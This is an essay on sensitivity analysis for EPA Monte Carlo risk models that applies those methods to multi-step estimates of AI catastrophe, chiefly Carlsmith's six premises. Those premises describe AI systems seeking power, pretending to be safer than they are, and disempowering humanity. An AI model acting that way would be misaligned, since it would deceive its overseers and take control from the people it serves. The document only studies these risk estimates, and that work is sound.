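# Sensitivity analysis for regulatory Monte Carlo models, and what it shows about estimates of AI catastrophe

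## Monte Carlo risk models and what EPA asks of their sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis is the systematic testing of how a model's result changes when its inputs or assumptions change. Engineers, economists and risk assessors use it to find out which inputs most affect the result. It is especially useful for Monte Carlo models, in which a computer repeats one calculation thousands of times with input values drawn at random from stated distributions, producing a distribution of results. The Monte Carlo method dates from 1946, when Stanislaw Ulam used it at Los Alamos to analyse uncertainty in the early hydrogen bomb project.

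The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the companies it regulates use Monte Carlo models to estimate how much of a chemical people take in, and since 1997 the EPA has expected these models to come with a sensitivity analysis. The techniques in its guidance apply to any estimate that multiplies uncertain numbers together. One example is the probability of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, which some writers calculate by splitting the event into steps and multiplying their probabilities.

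### From an exposure equation to a distribution of doses

Suppose a chemical has leaked into a town's water and an assessor wants to know the dose that residents swallow. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), written for the federal programme that cleans up hazardous waste sites, contains a standard equation for this. For a chemical with effects other than cancer, the number of years of exposure appears both above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

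dose = (C × I × F) / (W × 365)

where C is the concentration of the chemical in the water (milligrams per litre), I is intake (litres per day), F is frequency (days of exposure per year) and W is body weight (kilograms). The dose comes out in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

The traditional approach uses a single value for each input. Suppose the concentration is 0.1, a value invented for this illustration, and exposure occurs on 350 days a year. An adult who drinks 2 litres a day and weighs 70 kilograms, both example values from EPA, then receives a dose of about 0.0027. That number doesn't show how many residents take in more. EPA concedes that a high-end point estimate might fall at the 90th percentile of the population or at the 99.9th, and that the method does not show which.

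A Monte Carlo model replaces some of the single numbers with distributions. For tap water, EPA gives a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of intake follows a bell curve) in which about half of Americans drink more than a litre a day and a tenth drink more than two. For body weight, EPA's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), Appendix A of the same Superfund guidance, uses a lognormal distribution with a mean of 74.6 kilograms and a standard deviation of 12.2. The concentration and the frequency stay fixed in this illustration.

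The computer now draws one intake and one weight at random and calculates the dose. The first draw might be someone who drinks 2 litres and weighs 65 kilograms, with a dose of 0.0030. The next might be someone who drinks 1 litre and weighs 72 kilograms, with a dose of 0.0013. After several thousand draws, the assessor sorts the doses and reads off the percentile required for the decision. EPA suggests picturing each draw as one person and the whole run as a population, but warns that these people are virtual and don't correspond to any particular person.

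This example can be checked by hand, because a product or quotient of independent lognormal quantities is itself lognormal. The median dose is 0.0012 and the 95th percentile, the dose that 95 per cent of residents stay below, is 0.0033. The point estimate of 0.0027 lies at about the 91st percentile, so the old calculation was cautious but not extremely so, which could not be known without the distribution.

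Real assessments have more inputs, and distributions too awkward to handle with algebra, so people simulate them by computer. Because simulation adds sampling noise, EPA asks for enough draws that the percentiles that matter to the decision are stable from one run to the next. It sets no minimum number, and notes that 5,000 draws may be enough for a stable median but not a stable 95th percentile. The upper percentiles matter because Superfund managers generally base their decisions on a "reasonable maximum exposure", which in a probabilistic assessment means somewhere between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles.

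### Variability, uncertainty and why their rankings differ

The two distributions in the water example describe variability, the real differences between people in how much they drink and what they weigh. With more data, an assessor can describe those differences better but cannot reduce them. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge, for instance about the true average concentration in the town's supply, and further measurement can often reduce it. A quantity can be both variable and uncertain. For example, an assessor may know that people drink different amounts of water but not know how widely the amounts vary.

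EPA classifies uncertainty by whether it concerns the value of an input, the structure of the model (whether the equation is the right one), or the scenario, as when an assessor has overlooked a way people are exposed to the chemical. The same data can describe both variability and uncertainty. Survey records of the hours that workers spend indoors yield a distribution across workers, which is variability, and a distribution for the average worker's hours, which is uncertainty because the survey reached only some workers. The two curves may look much the same on a chart, so the assessor has to label them.

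The distinction matters for sensitivity analysis because the inputs can rank differently for variability and for uncertainty. In the water example, differences in intake account for about 93 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the dose, and differences in weight for the other 7. Concentration accounts for none of it, since the assessor entered it as one number. But suppose the town has only a few water samples, and the true average could plausibly be half or double the assumed figure. The 95th-percentile dose would then also halve or double, to 0.0017 or 0.0066. A survey of 5,000 people would fix the typical intake to within about 2 per cent, so most of the uncertainty would come from concentration.

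EPA draws the same lesson from its own worked example, which calculates a hazard index for a single chemical that people take in through both tap water and soil. A concentration entered as a point estimate contributes nothing to the variance, but it may still contribute greatly to the uncertainty.

An assessor can get both rankings from one model by running a two-dimensional simulation. An outer loop draws one possible value for each uncertain quantity, such as the average concentration in the soil. An inner loop then simulates the whole population with those values and returns one 95th percentile. Repeating the outer loop gives many 95th percentiles, and their spread measures the uncertainty. In EPA's illustration, the average soil concentration accounted for more than half of the uncertainty in the 95th-percentile risk. Doubling the soil samples from 25 to 50 lowered the upper end of the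 90 per cent interval from 22 in a million to 9.5 in a million.

Assessors need an uncertainty ranking to help decision-makers choose what to measure next, and a variability ranking to help them choose whom to protect. EPA gives the example of a recreational area where the frequency of visits drives the risk because cyclists, hikers and picnickers use the land so differently. Collecting more data on visits would not reduce those differences, and the sensible response may be to concentrate the cleanup on the area's heaviest users.

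### What the 1997 documents ask for

In EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997), Deputy Administrator Fred Hansen accepted Monte Carlo analysis as a viable tool "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions" and set eight Conditions for Acceptance for probabilistic assessments submitted to the agency for review. Two of the conditions directly concern sensitivity.

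Condition 3 has two parts. The assessor must present and discuss the results of sensitivity analyses in the report. The assessor should also use those analyses to decide which chemicals, exposure pathways and factors deserve probabilistic treatment at all. (An exposure pathway is a route by which a chemical reaches people, such as drinking water or swallowed soil.)

Condition 4 concerns dependence, the tendency of inputs to be high or low together. The assessor must discuss whether moderate to strong dependences exist, account for them in the analysis, and describe their effect on the distribution of the result. In the water example, heavier people may well drink more. If the logarithms of intake and weight had a correlation of 0.5, the 95th-percentile dose would fall from 0.0033 to 0.0029, because a large intake would more often be divided by a large body weight.

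The other conditions cover purpose, documentation, the choice of distributions, numerical stability, comparison with point estimates and consistency with the toxicity figures. Some of these also involve sensitivity analysis. Condition 2, for example, calls for documentation of every assumption that significantly affects the results, and an assessor can hardly identify those assumptions without testing them.

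EPA's detailed guidance is in *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), which an agency panel drew up after a workshop of practitioners in May 1996. The panel defined sensitivity analysis narrowly as an attempt to rank the inputs by their contribution to the spread of the result, and more broadly as an examination of how conclusions may change if models, data or assumptions change. Most of what follows in the document depends on the broader definition.

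Principle 1 calls for tests before the main simulation. Assessors should try plausible alternative model structures and check whether the result changes, both in the middle of the distribution and in the tails. They should find out which pathways dominate the total, which inputs contribute most to the spread, and whether the assumed shapes of the input distributions matter. They should also examine known or suspected dependences. Under Principle 2, they can then use distributions only for the pathways and inputs that proved significant, and use single values for the rest.

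Under EPA's Principle 3, when there is little evidence about an important input, the assessor should choose the widest family of distributions consistent with current knowledge, and test whether the conclusions hold when the shape of the distribution changes. Under Principle 14, if the assessor suspects that inputs are dependent but has no data to measure the dependence, they should try a range of assumed dependences and report the effects.

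Principles 1 and 2 limit what the later ranking can show. A preliminary test decides which inputs receive a distribution, and the ranking can cover only those inputs. An input that the assessor fixed too early will therefore show no influence, however much it matters. The panel warned assessors against eliminating inputs prematurely, told them to name every input they had eliminated and explain why, and asked them to keep reviewing the fixed values so that nobody mistakes these for true constants. The Superfund appendix gives two further reasons to keep minor distributions. Several small sources of spread may together be substantial, and readers may distrust an analysis that has dropped them.

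The 1997 policy has one large gap, the dose-response step of human health assessments, where assessors estimate how much harm a given dose does. Hansen excluded this step until the agency had studied the matter further, so for human health the conditions cover only how much of a chemical people take in. The exclusion does not apply to ecological assessments.

### How far "required" goes

An assessor who sends EPA a Monte Carlo analysis without a sensitivity analysis has failed to meet a stated condition, and a reviewer can object on that ground. But in the policy's "Legal Effect" section, EPA says that the policy is not a binding norm, that the agency has discretion over how each assessment is conducted, and that departures from the policy are not a legitimate reason to delay a decision. The Superfund guidance opens with a similar disclaimer. EPA also does not ask for Monte Carlo analysis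 in every case, and it describes its principles as a minimum set that should not stand in the way of better methods.

Nor does the agency prescribe a technique. The 1997 panel remarked that certain measures based on ranks had proved useful and that scatter plots can be very effective, and left the choice there. EPA's 2001 appendix is much longer on method and just as permissive. It lists eight kinds of index:

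- the share of total risk that each pathway contributes
- plain inspection of the risk equation
- sensitivity ratios
- sensitivity scores, which weight those ratios by the spread of each input
- graphs such as scatter plots
- correlation coefficients
- regression coefficients
- a test of whether an input's values look different among the highest-risk draws

EPA holds that no single approach to sensitivity analysis suits every model and that applying several will often make sense. But it insists on a record clear enough for a third party to repeat the work.

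The appendix also gives no cut-off for calling an input influential. EPA "does not recommend a quantitative metric or rule of thumb" and leaves the judgement to each case. The closest it comes is an example in its overview of methods, which counts a pathway that supplies less than 5 per cent of total risk as a very small contributor. Two competent assessors could therefore run identical tests and disagree about which inputs are influential, while both following the guidance.

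EPA sorts the methods into three tiers. In tier 1, the assessor changes single numbers and recalculates. In tier 2, the assessor runs a Monte Carlo model of either variability or uncertainty. In tier 3, the assessor runs a two-dimensional model that represents the two separately.

The table shows how EPA treats each technique. "Condition" means the 1997 policy makes it a condition of acceptance, "suggested" means the Guiding Principles say assessors should use it, and "named" means EPA describes it as one option among several.

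| Technique | Question it answers | Standing with EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting some sensitivity analysis | Which inputs and assumptions drive the result? | Condition 3 |
| Discussing and modelling dependence | Do inputs move together, and does that change the result? | Condition 4 |
| Trying a range of dependences where data are lacking | How wrong could the result be if the inputs are linked in an unknown way? | Suggested (principle 14) |
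| Alternative distributions | Does the result survive a different shape for an input? | Suggested (principles 1 and 3) |
| Alternative model structures | Does the result survive a different equation or set of pathways? | Suggested (principle 1) |
| Sensitivity ratio | By what percentage does the result change for each 1 per cent change in one input? | Named (Appendix A) |
| Rank correlation | Do high values of an input go with high values of the result? | Named (1997 principles and Appendix A) |
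| Tornado plot | Which inputs matter most, and in which direction? | Named (Appendix A) |
| Contribution to variance | What share of the result's spread comes from this input? | Named (Appendix A) |

The tests in the middle of the table are the easiest to skip. The panel traced condition 3 back to principles 1 and 2, so it plainly intended assessors to examine model structure as well as inputs, but the condition mentions only "the results of sensitivity analyses". A report with one tornado plot would meet that wording without testing the model's structure. Commercial simulation software produces such a plot almost automatically, whereas someone has to devise and build an alternative model.

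### Whether the guidance still stands in 2026

The documents are old and the agency has been reorganised since 2025, so they may no longer be current. In May 2026 EPA still posted the 1997 policy on its website, on a page last updated in August 2025 that had no notice of withdrawal. The menu on that page also lists the Superfund volume among the agency's risk assessment guidance. The air office's policy list, on EPA's *Risk Assessment and Modeling* pages, includes the 1997 policy too. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* has a separate page, last revised in August 2024.

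The main federal change is Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 30 days to tell agencies how to carry it out. One of its nine tenets is that science should be "communicative of error and uncertainty". The order also aims to make agencies transparent about their assumptions, as quoted in the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*.

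All of this is consistent with the 1997 conditions. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), the agency's first report under the order, published in January, lists "conducting and reporting sensitivity analyses" and analyzing alternative scenarios among the ways EPA communicates uncertainty. It says sensitivity analyses are meant to show how changes in assumptions or inputs affect the outcome and to identify the main sources of uncertainty. The second report, which has the same title and year, covers August 2025 to January 2026 and describes agency-wide guidance and metrics as still under development. It contains no new rule on Monte Carlo analysis and does not mention the 1997 policy.

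A memorandum of 27 April 2026 may matter more in practice. In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, Fotouhi (2026), EPA's Deputy Administrator, wrote that the regulatory programme offices (air, water, chemicals and land) are best placed to decide how to conduct every element of a risk assessment. The main target was IRIS, a central EPA programme that had set toxicity values for the whole agency since 1985. The memorandum doesn't change the 1997 conditions or weaken them on paper, because they already gave the agency discretion in each case. But it makes the air and chemicals offices more likely to handle sensitivity analysis differently.

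Fotouhi's main complaint is about sensitivity to assumptions. Fotouhi argues that several cautious assumptions combined can yield a "safe" exposure far below the levels that occur naturally in the human body. For ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals rely on to sterilise equipment, Fotouhi reports that the choice of dose-response model and the use of the upper confidence limit were enough to make the IRIS value up to five times lower. The choice of dose-response model is a question of model structure, and it arose in the one part of human health assessment that the 1997 conditions do not cover.

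## Multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe and the example used throughout

Like the dose equation, a multi-step estimate of AI catastrophe multiplies uncertain numbers, but these are the probabilities of steps that must all occur. People who work on AI risk often call the result "p(doom)", though they disagree about what counts as doom.

The multiplication follows from a basic rule of probability. The chance that two things both happen equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. If there is a 65 per cent chance that people will be able to build a machine, and an 80 per cent chance that they will want to if they can, there is a 52 per cent chance of both. The steps need not be independent, because each probability takes the earlier steps as given.

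### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In it, he asked how likely humanity is to permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it.

Carlsmith's report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could gain by having power over people. The table uses "advanced systems" to mean systems with all three properties, and it gives Carlsmith's six premises in plain words. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

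| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: building advanced systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
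| 4. Damage: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

The probability for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by investigations at Open Philanthropy. He gave the second premise 80 per cent because collections of specialised systems, none of them a planner, might do most of the work instead. On the third, he expected it to be very difficult to build a system that is safe in every circumstance, but found it much harder to judge how difficult it would be to build one that is safe in the circumstances it will actually meet. Systems might pretend to be safer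 than they are, but developers will be looking out for that, and ordinary testing should catch many other faults. For the fourth, he weighed the likelihood of early warnings against the number of companies and governments involved, some of them careless. The fifth is far from certain because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control. He said he hadn't thought very much about the sixth.

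The probability given to a premise depends on which earlier premises are assumed. Carlsmith's probability for the third premise fell from 40 to 35 per cent when he stated a version that didn't assume the second, because an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying without strong incentives. He warned that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and so may treat the steps as less connected than they are. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities in a similar chain, accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but argues that telling yourself you are conditioning on the earlier stages isn't enough to avoid this mistake.

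Carlsmith treated 5 per cent as a rough estimate. Low-end values for every premise gave him about 1 per cent, and high-end values gave about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Inputs need not be extreme to produce such a range, since six premises at 46 per cent each give 1 per cent, and six at 86 per cent each give 40 per cent. He also ran a rough simulation that drew each premise from a range. This narrowed the span somewhat, because six separate draws are seldom all high or all low, but he noted that this kind of sampling misses some correlations.

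He also regarded the product as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, systems outside his definition might seek power, or people might build advanced systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases, and called the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

In May 2022, thirteen months after the report came out, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but left the six original numbers in place, so they no longer give his overall estimate. They are used here to illustrate techniques, for which a short list of published inputs is convenient.

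### Newer forecasts and newer chains

The feasibility premise is a forecast about AI progress, and Carlsmith invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. A reader who is now certain that advanced systems will be feasible by 2070 can set the premise to 1, which raises the product of the six premises from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. This is still below the figure Carlsmith gave in 2022, unless the reader also scales up Carlsmith's allowance for scenarios outside the six premises.

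Changing only the first number is not quite right, however, because the others may also depend on when advanced systems arrive. Carlsmith noted, in setting the third premise (alignment) at 40 per cent, that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress. Someone who expects advanced systems in the 2030s can't count on having that long, and should probably raise the third premise as well.

Recent writers have continued to multiply. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has four probabilities and two routes to catastrophe:

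p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The last two probabilities cover two ways in which a takeover can end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. A takeover goes well only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, this estimate is a sum of two products, so a low p₃ does not by itself make the total low.

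Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, started from eleven claims that contradict the case for doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). Robins put the probability of that claim at 5 per cent, down from 15 per cent a year earlier. Working through the chain of claims gave a 42.2 per cent chance of doom. Robins then averaged this figure with 0.88 per cent, the median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of predicting events. The superforecasters' figure received 60 per cent of the weight, and the result was 17.4 per cent.

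A year earlier, Robins had published an estimate of 3.38 per cent. The result of the chain had risen only from 37.5 to 42.2 per cent since then, and most of the increase in the final estimate came from Robins deciding that the earlier method had discounted that result far too heavily. Under the old discount, the new probabilities would have given about 4 per cent. So the largest influence on the answer in this case was the choice of discount, which is not one of the steps in the chain.

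Other writers lay out the steps but decline to multiply their probabilities. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace a path from an initial hazard through failed intervention to a permanent loss, and insist that each transition needs its own evidence. They give no probability of extinction. They object that a single product for all routes would hide the differences between routes such as misaligned AI, deliberate misuse and reckless competition.

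### What the inputs measure

EPA's distribution for body weight describes real people, and anyone who doubts it can weigh a new sample. Carlsmith's alignment premise, that it will be much harder to build safe advanced systems than dangerous ones, can't be checked by sampling because it will turn out true or false only once. His 40 per cent is a degree of belief in that premise. In EPA's terms, all six of his premises involve only uncertainty, with no variability.

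People's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary enormously. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) collected some of them. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk at around 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10 to 20 per cent, but also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

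Carlsmith would concede much of this. He asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly", and said that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being concerned about them. He defends using numbers because two people can agree on a phrase like "significant risk" while meaning very different things, whereas numbers at least let them find the step on which they disagree. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but they are still not data, so a simulation of the six premises could not, as it stands, meet EPA's condition of adequate supporting data.

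### What a distribution over a probability could mean

A Monte Carlo model of the six premises requires replacing each premise's probability with a distribution over possible values, called a second-order distribution. For example, the distribution for the alignment premise might put most of its weight between 20 and 60 per cent. Since a premise is either true or false, it is not obvious what this spread represents, and there are at least three possible answers.

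The curve could describe disagreement between experts, showing how often different numbers occur among the people asked, such as the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave widely differing figures. This is the closest parallel to body weight, since one can survey more experts. But a larger survey only gives a better picture of expert opinion, and if everyone relies on the same mistaken argument, the curve will be narrow and wrong. If the simulation draws each premise separately, it may also combine one expert's view on feasibility with another's on alignment, and calculate the result for a set of views that no expert holds.

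A range could instead describe one person's doubt about their own number. *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tool that Herrington made with colleagues at AI Safety Camp 2026. Users put their own probabilities on a ready-made tree of threats and may enter a range for each one, because someone who says 60 per cent today might say 50 or 70 on another day. The tool can treat the ends of the range as 10th and 90th percentiles, fit a distribution to them and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A range of this kind reflects how unsteady a person's judgement is, so a dogmatic person's range will be narrow whether or not they know anything about the subject.

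Lastly, the spread could describe how far new evidence might move the number. In a footnote about how to define an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith finds it odd to be 50 per cent confident that one's own confidence exceeds 90 per cent, and prefers to state what one would believe after thinking for six months. This version has a definite meaning, and an assessor can use it to choose what to study next. But its width depends on how much further thought or evidence is assumed. Six months' thought might move 40 per cent to 30 or 50, whereas waiting until 2070 would settle whether most of the premises are true.

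Probability theory also requires a person's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Carlsmith points out in a later essay that nobody should therefore think it more than 50 per cent likely that their probability for something will double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will rise tenfold. If someone at 5 per cent gave a 60 per cent chance to reaching 10, that average would be at least 6, so their probability should already be above 5.

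By the same averaging, the number to take from a second-order distribution is its mean when a decision depends on the event itself. If you think the right figure for a premise is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent, your probability that the premise is true is 40 per cent, and the spread around it makes no difference. The spread matters for questions about the judgement, such as whose number to challenge or what to investigate.

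### The running example

The running example gives each of Carlsmith's six premises a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. The mean is a / (a + b), and a larger a + b concentrates the distribution more tightly around the mean. Each premise's mean equals Carlsmith's 2021 number, and a + b is always 4. For alignment difficulty, which has a mean of 0.40, a = 1.6 and b = 2.4, and a little over half of the draws fall between 0.2 and 0.6.

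If the mean is m, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m) / 5). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean and squaring the result gives the squared coefficient of variation, or squared CV, which equals (1 − m) / (5m). It measures spread relative to the mean, which is what matters when numbers are multiplied together.

| Premise | Mean | Standard deviation | Squared CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 0.65 | 0.213 | 0.108 |
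| 2. Incentives | 0.80 | 0.179 | 0.050 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 0.219 | 0.300 |
| 4. Damage | 0.65 | 0.213 | 0.108 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.219 | 0.300 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.097 | 0.011 |

The squared CV of body weight in EPA's distribution is about 0.027, at most a tenth of the value for either alignment difficulty or disempowerment.

The computer draws one value for each of the six premises, multiplies them and repeats. The draws are independent, so a high draw for alignment difficulty does not make a high draw for disempowerment more likely. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities does not require this independence, because the rule concerns whether the events happen, not whether errors in the six estimates are related. The assumption is doubtful, since a person who is too pessimistic about alignment may well be too pessimistic about disempowerment.

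Independence does make the arithmetic easy enough to do by hand. The mean of the product is the product of the means, 5.1 per cent. Adding 1 to each factor's squared CV, multiplying the six sums and subtracting 1 gives the product's squared CV, 1.20. The standard deviation is √1.20 times the mean, or 5.6 per cent.

The distribution is lopsided, since its standard deviation is larger than its mean and its values can't go below zero. The median is a little over 3 per cent, and a long tail of high draws pulls the mean up. About two thirds of the draws lie between 1 and 10 per cent, and about 15 per cent lie above 10. Some people have used simulations of this type to reach much more reassuring conclusions than Carlsmith's. Bates's best estimate in *Dissolving AI Risk*, for example, was 1.6 per cent.

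The spreads are illustrative and do not come from measurements or from Carlsmith. Two thirds of the draws fall between 1 and 10 per cent, the range over which his own estimate moved, but this is a coincidence and not evidence that 4 is the right value for a + b. If a + b were 9, every squared CV in the table would halve.

Because all six premises share one value of a + b, each premise's squared CV depends only on its mean. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the largest relative spreads because Carlsmith gave them the lowest probabilities. He said he found the alignment premise hard to think about, which might justify a wide distribution. But the formula gives the narrowest distribution to the last premise, which he said he had barely thought about.

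## Changing one input at a time: sensitivity ratios and tornado plots

The easiest way to test Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent is to change one premise, leave the other five alone and multiply again. This is a tier 1 test in EPA's scheme. The awkward part is comparing inputs that come in different units, since five extra kilograms of body weight and five extra litres of water a day are hardly equal changes. The sensitivity ratio gets round this by working in percentages:

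sensitivity ratio = ((Y₂ − Y₁) / Y₁) ÷ ((X₂ − X₁) / X₁)

Here X₁ and Y₁ are the input and the result before the change, and X₂ and Y₂ are their values after it. An input has a ratio of 2 if raising it by 1 per cent raises the result by 2 per cent, and a negative ratio if the result falls as the input rises. Economists call this ratio an elasticity. EPA distinguishes between a local ratio, where the assessor usually changes the input by 5 per cent, and a range ratio, where the assessor moves it across its whole plausible range.

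### EPA's hazard index

EPA's worked example concerns adults who take in one chemical at work, through tap water and through soil. The result is a hazard index, which divides a person's average daily dose by the reference dose, the daily amount that EPA considers unlikely to do harm over a lifetime. An index above 1 means that the dose exceeds that amount. The equation is

hazard index = (water + soil) × F × D / (W × T × R)

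where "water" and "soil" are the milligrams that the body absorbs from each on a day of exposure (concentration × intake × fraction absorbed). F and W are exposure frequency and body weight, as in the dose equation. D is the duration of exposure in years, T is the number of days over which EPA averages the dose, and R is the reference dose.

With inputs for a reasonable maximum exposure, a worker drinks 2 litres a day of water that contains 40 milligrams of the chemical per litre, and absorbs half of it, or 40 milligrams. If the worker weighs 75 kilograms and is exposed 350 days a year, and the reference dose is 0.5, the index for water is 1.02. Soil adds 0.15, so the total is 1.17, of which water contributes 87 per cent.

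EPA raised each input by 5 per cent, and then by 50 per cent, with these results:

| Input | Starting value | Ratio for a 5% rise | Ratio for a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure frequency | 350 days a year | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Body weight | 75 kg | −0.89 | −0.67 |
| Water intake | 2 litres a day | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fraction absorbed from water | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Soil intake | 0.1 kg a day | 0.13 | 0.13 |
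| Fraction absorbed from soil | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Exposure duration | 7 years | 0 | 0 |

Exposure frequency could rise by only 4.3 per cent in either test, because a year has 365 days. Its ratio is 1 because it multiplies both pathways. Water intake affects only the water pathway, which makes up 87 per cent of the index, so a 10 per cent rise in intake raises the index by 8.7 per cent. The ratios of 0.87 and 0.13 are the two pathways' shares of the index.

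Exposure duration has a ratio of 0, even though it varies more, relative to its mean, than any other input in the example. It cancels, as it did in the dose equation, because EPA averages the dose over the period of exposure, so T is D in days. Raising the duration from 7 years to 10.5 leaves the hazard index at 1.17. Longer exposure does raise estimated cancer risk, because EPA averages that dose over a whole lifetime, however long the exposure lasts. Duration then doesn't cancel, and its ratio is 1. An assessor who raised D in the hazard index but forgot to raise T would also get a ratio of 1, by mistake.

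Two of the printed figures do not follow from EPA's inputs. The soil concentration in the appendix, 90 milligrams per kilogram, gives a soil index of 0.07, not the printed 0.15, which would need a concentration of about 200. EPA's formula for inputs in the denominator gives body weight a ratio of −0.95 for a 5 per cent rise, not the printed −0.89. Correcting both figures does not change the ranking of the inputs.

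### Why the factors in a product tie

Suppose a result is a product, Y = A × B, and the assessor raises A by a fraction d. The new result is (1 + d) × A × B, so Y also rises by the fraction d, and the sensitivity ratio is d / d = 1. Every factor in a product has this ratio, regardless of its value, the size of the change, or how uncertain it is. An input in the denominator, such as body weight, has a ratio of −1 / (1 + d), which depends only on the size of the change. If the model adds its inputs, as in Y = A + B, the ratio for A is A / (A + B), its share of the total.

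An assessor can therefore work out most sensitivity ratios for an ordinary exposure equation before doing any calculation. EPA warns that the ratios give little information about the relative contributions of inputs in such models. When the agency repeated its test on the tap water pathway alone, water intake, the fraction absorbed and exposure frequency all had ratios of exactly 1.00. Exposure frequency had ranked first for the full index, yet it accounts for less than 5 per cent of the index's variance in EPA's simulation. EPA concludes that assessors should use the ratios to find the dominant pathway, and other methods to rank the inputs within it.

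Ratios are much more useful for models that are not simple products. ITRC's *Model Sensitivity Analysis Fact Sheet* (2026), guidance from a coalition of US state environmental regulators, works through BioVapor, a model of how petroleum vapours from polluted ground seep into buildings. Raising soil porosity by 20 per cent multiplied the predicted indoor benzene level by more than six, a ratio of about 27. Lowering it by 20 per cent cut the level by 95 per cent, a ratio of about 5. Changing the foundation's thickness by the same percentage had no effect. These differences are harder to predict from the equation than they would be for a simple product.

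### The six premises, and their opposites

Carlsmith's estimate is the product of six premises' probabilities, so each premise has a sensitivity ratio of 1. If alignment difficulty rises by a tenth, from 40 to 44 per cent, the result also rises by a tenth, from 5.14 to 5.65 per cent. Raising incentives by a tenth, from 80 to 88 per cent, gives the same result. Halving any premise halves the estimate. The ratios therefore don't help a reader decide which premise to argue about. They also don't show that the last premise, at 95 per cent, cannot rise by a tenth without exceeding 100 per cent.

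The tie also depends on wording. Carlsmith worried that stating the premises as steps towards disaster might affect the numbers people give, so in an appendix he restated each one as its opposite. He gives a 35 per cent chance that advanced systems will not be feasible, a 60 per cent chance that alignment will not be so difficult, and so on to a 5 per cent chance that disempowerment would not be a catastrophe. These numbers contain the same information as the originals but have different sensitivity ratios.

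If a premise has probability p, the probability that it is false is q = 1 − p. Raising q by a small fraction d lowers p by q × d, or by a fraction (q / p) × d of p. The result is proportional to p, so the sensitivity ratio measured on q is −q / p. This is −0.6 / 0.4 = −1.5 for alignment difficulty and −0.05 / 0.95, or about −0.05, for the last premise. The two premises are equally influential when the ratio is measured on p, but alignment difficulty has nearly thirty times the influence when it is measured on q.

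Sensitivity ratios also depend on how the result is worded. Carlsmith's appendix puts the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe at about 95 per cent. If an assessor uses that figure as the result, the six premises again have equal ratios, this time −0.05. Raising alignment difficulty from 40 to 44 per cent lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 94.9 to 94.3 per cent, so the conclusion seems hardly to depend on its premises, although the chance of catastrophe has risen by a tenth.

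EPA's absorption fractions have the same weakness. The fraction that the body absorbs from soil has a ratio of 0.13, while the fraction it doesn't absorb, 70 per cent, would have a ratio of about −0.3. Litres of water avoid the problem because they have no such opposite. It affects only quantities that run from 0 to 1, which include every input to a multi-step estimate.

### The sensitivity score

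A ratio treats a 5 per cent change in body weight and a 5 per cent change in water intake as equally likely, though people differ far more in how much they drink than in what they weigh. The sensitivity score corrects for this by multiplying the ratio by a measure of the input's relative spread:

sensitivity score = sensitivity ratio × CV

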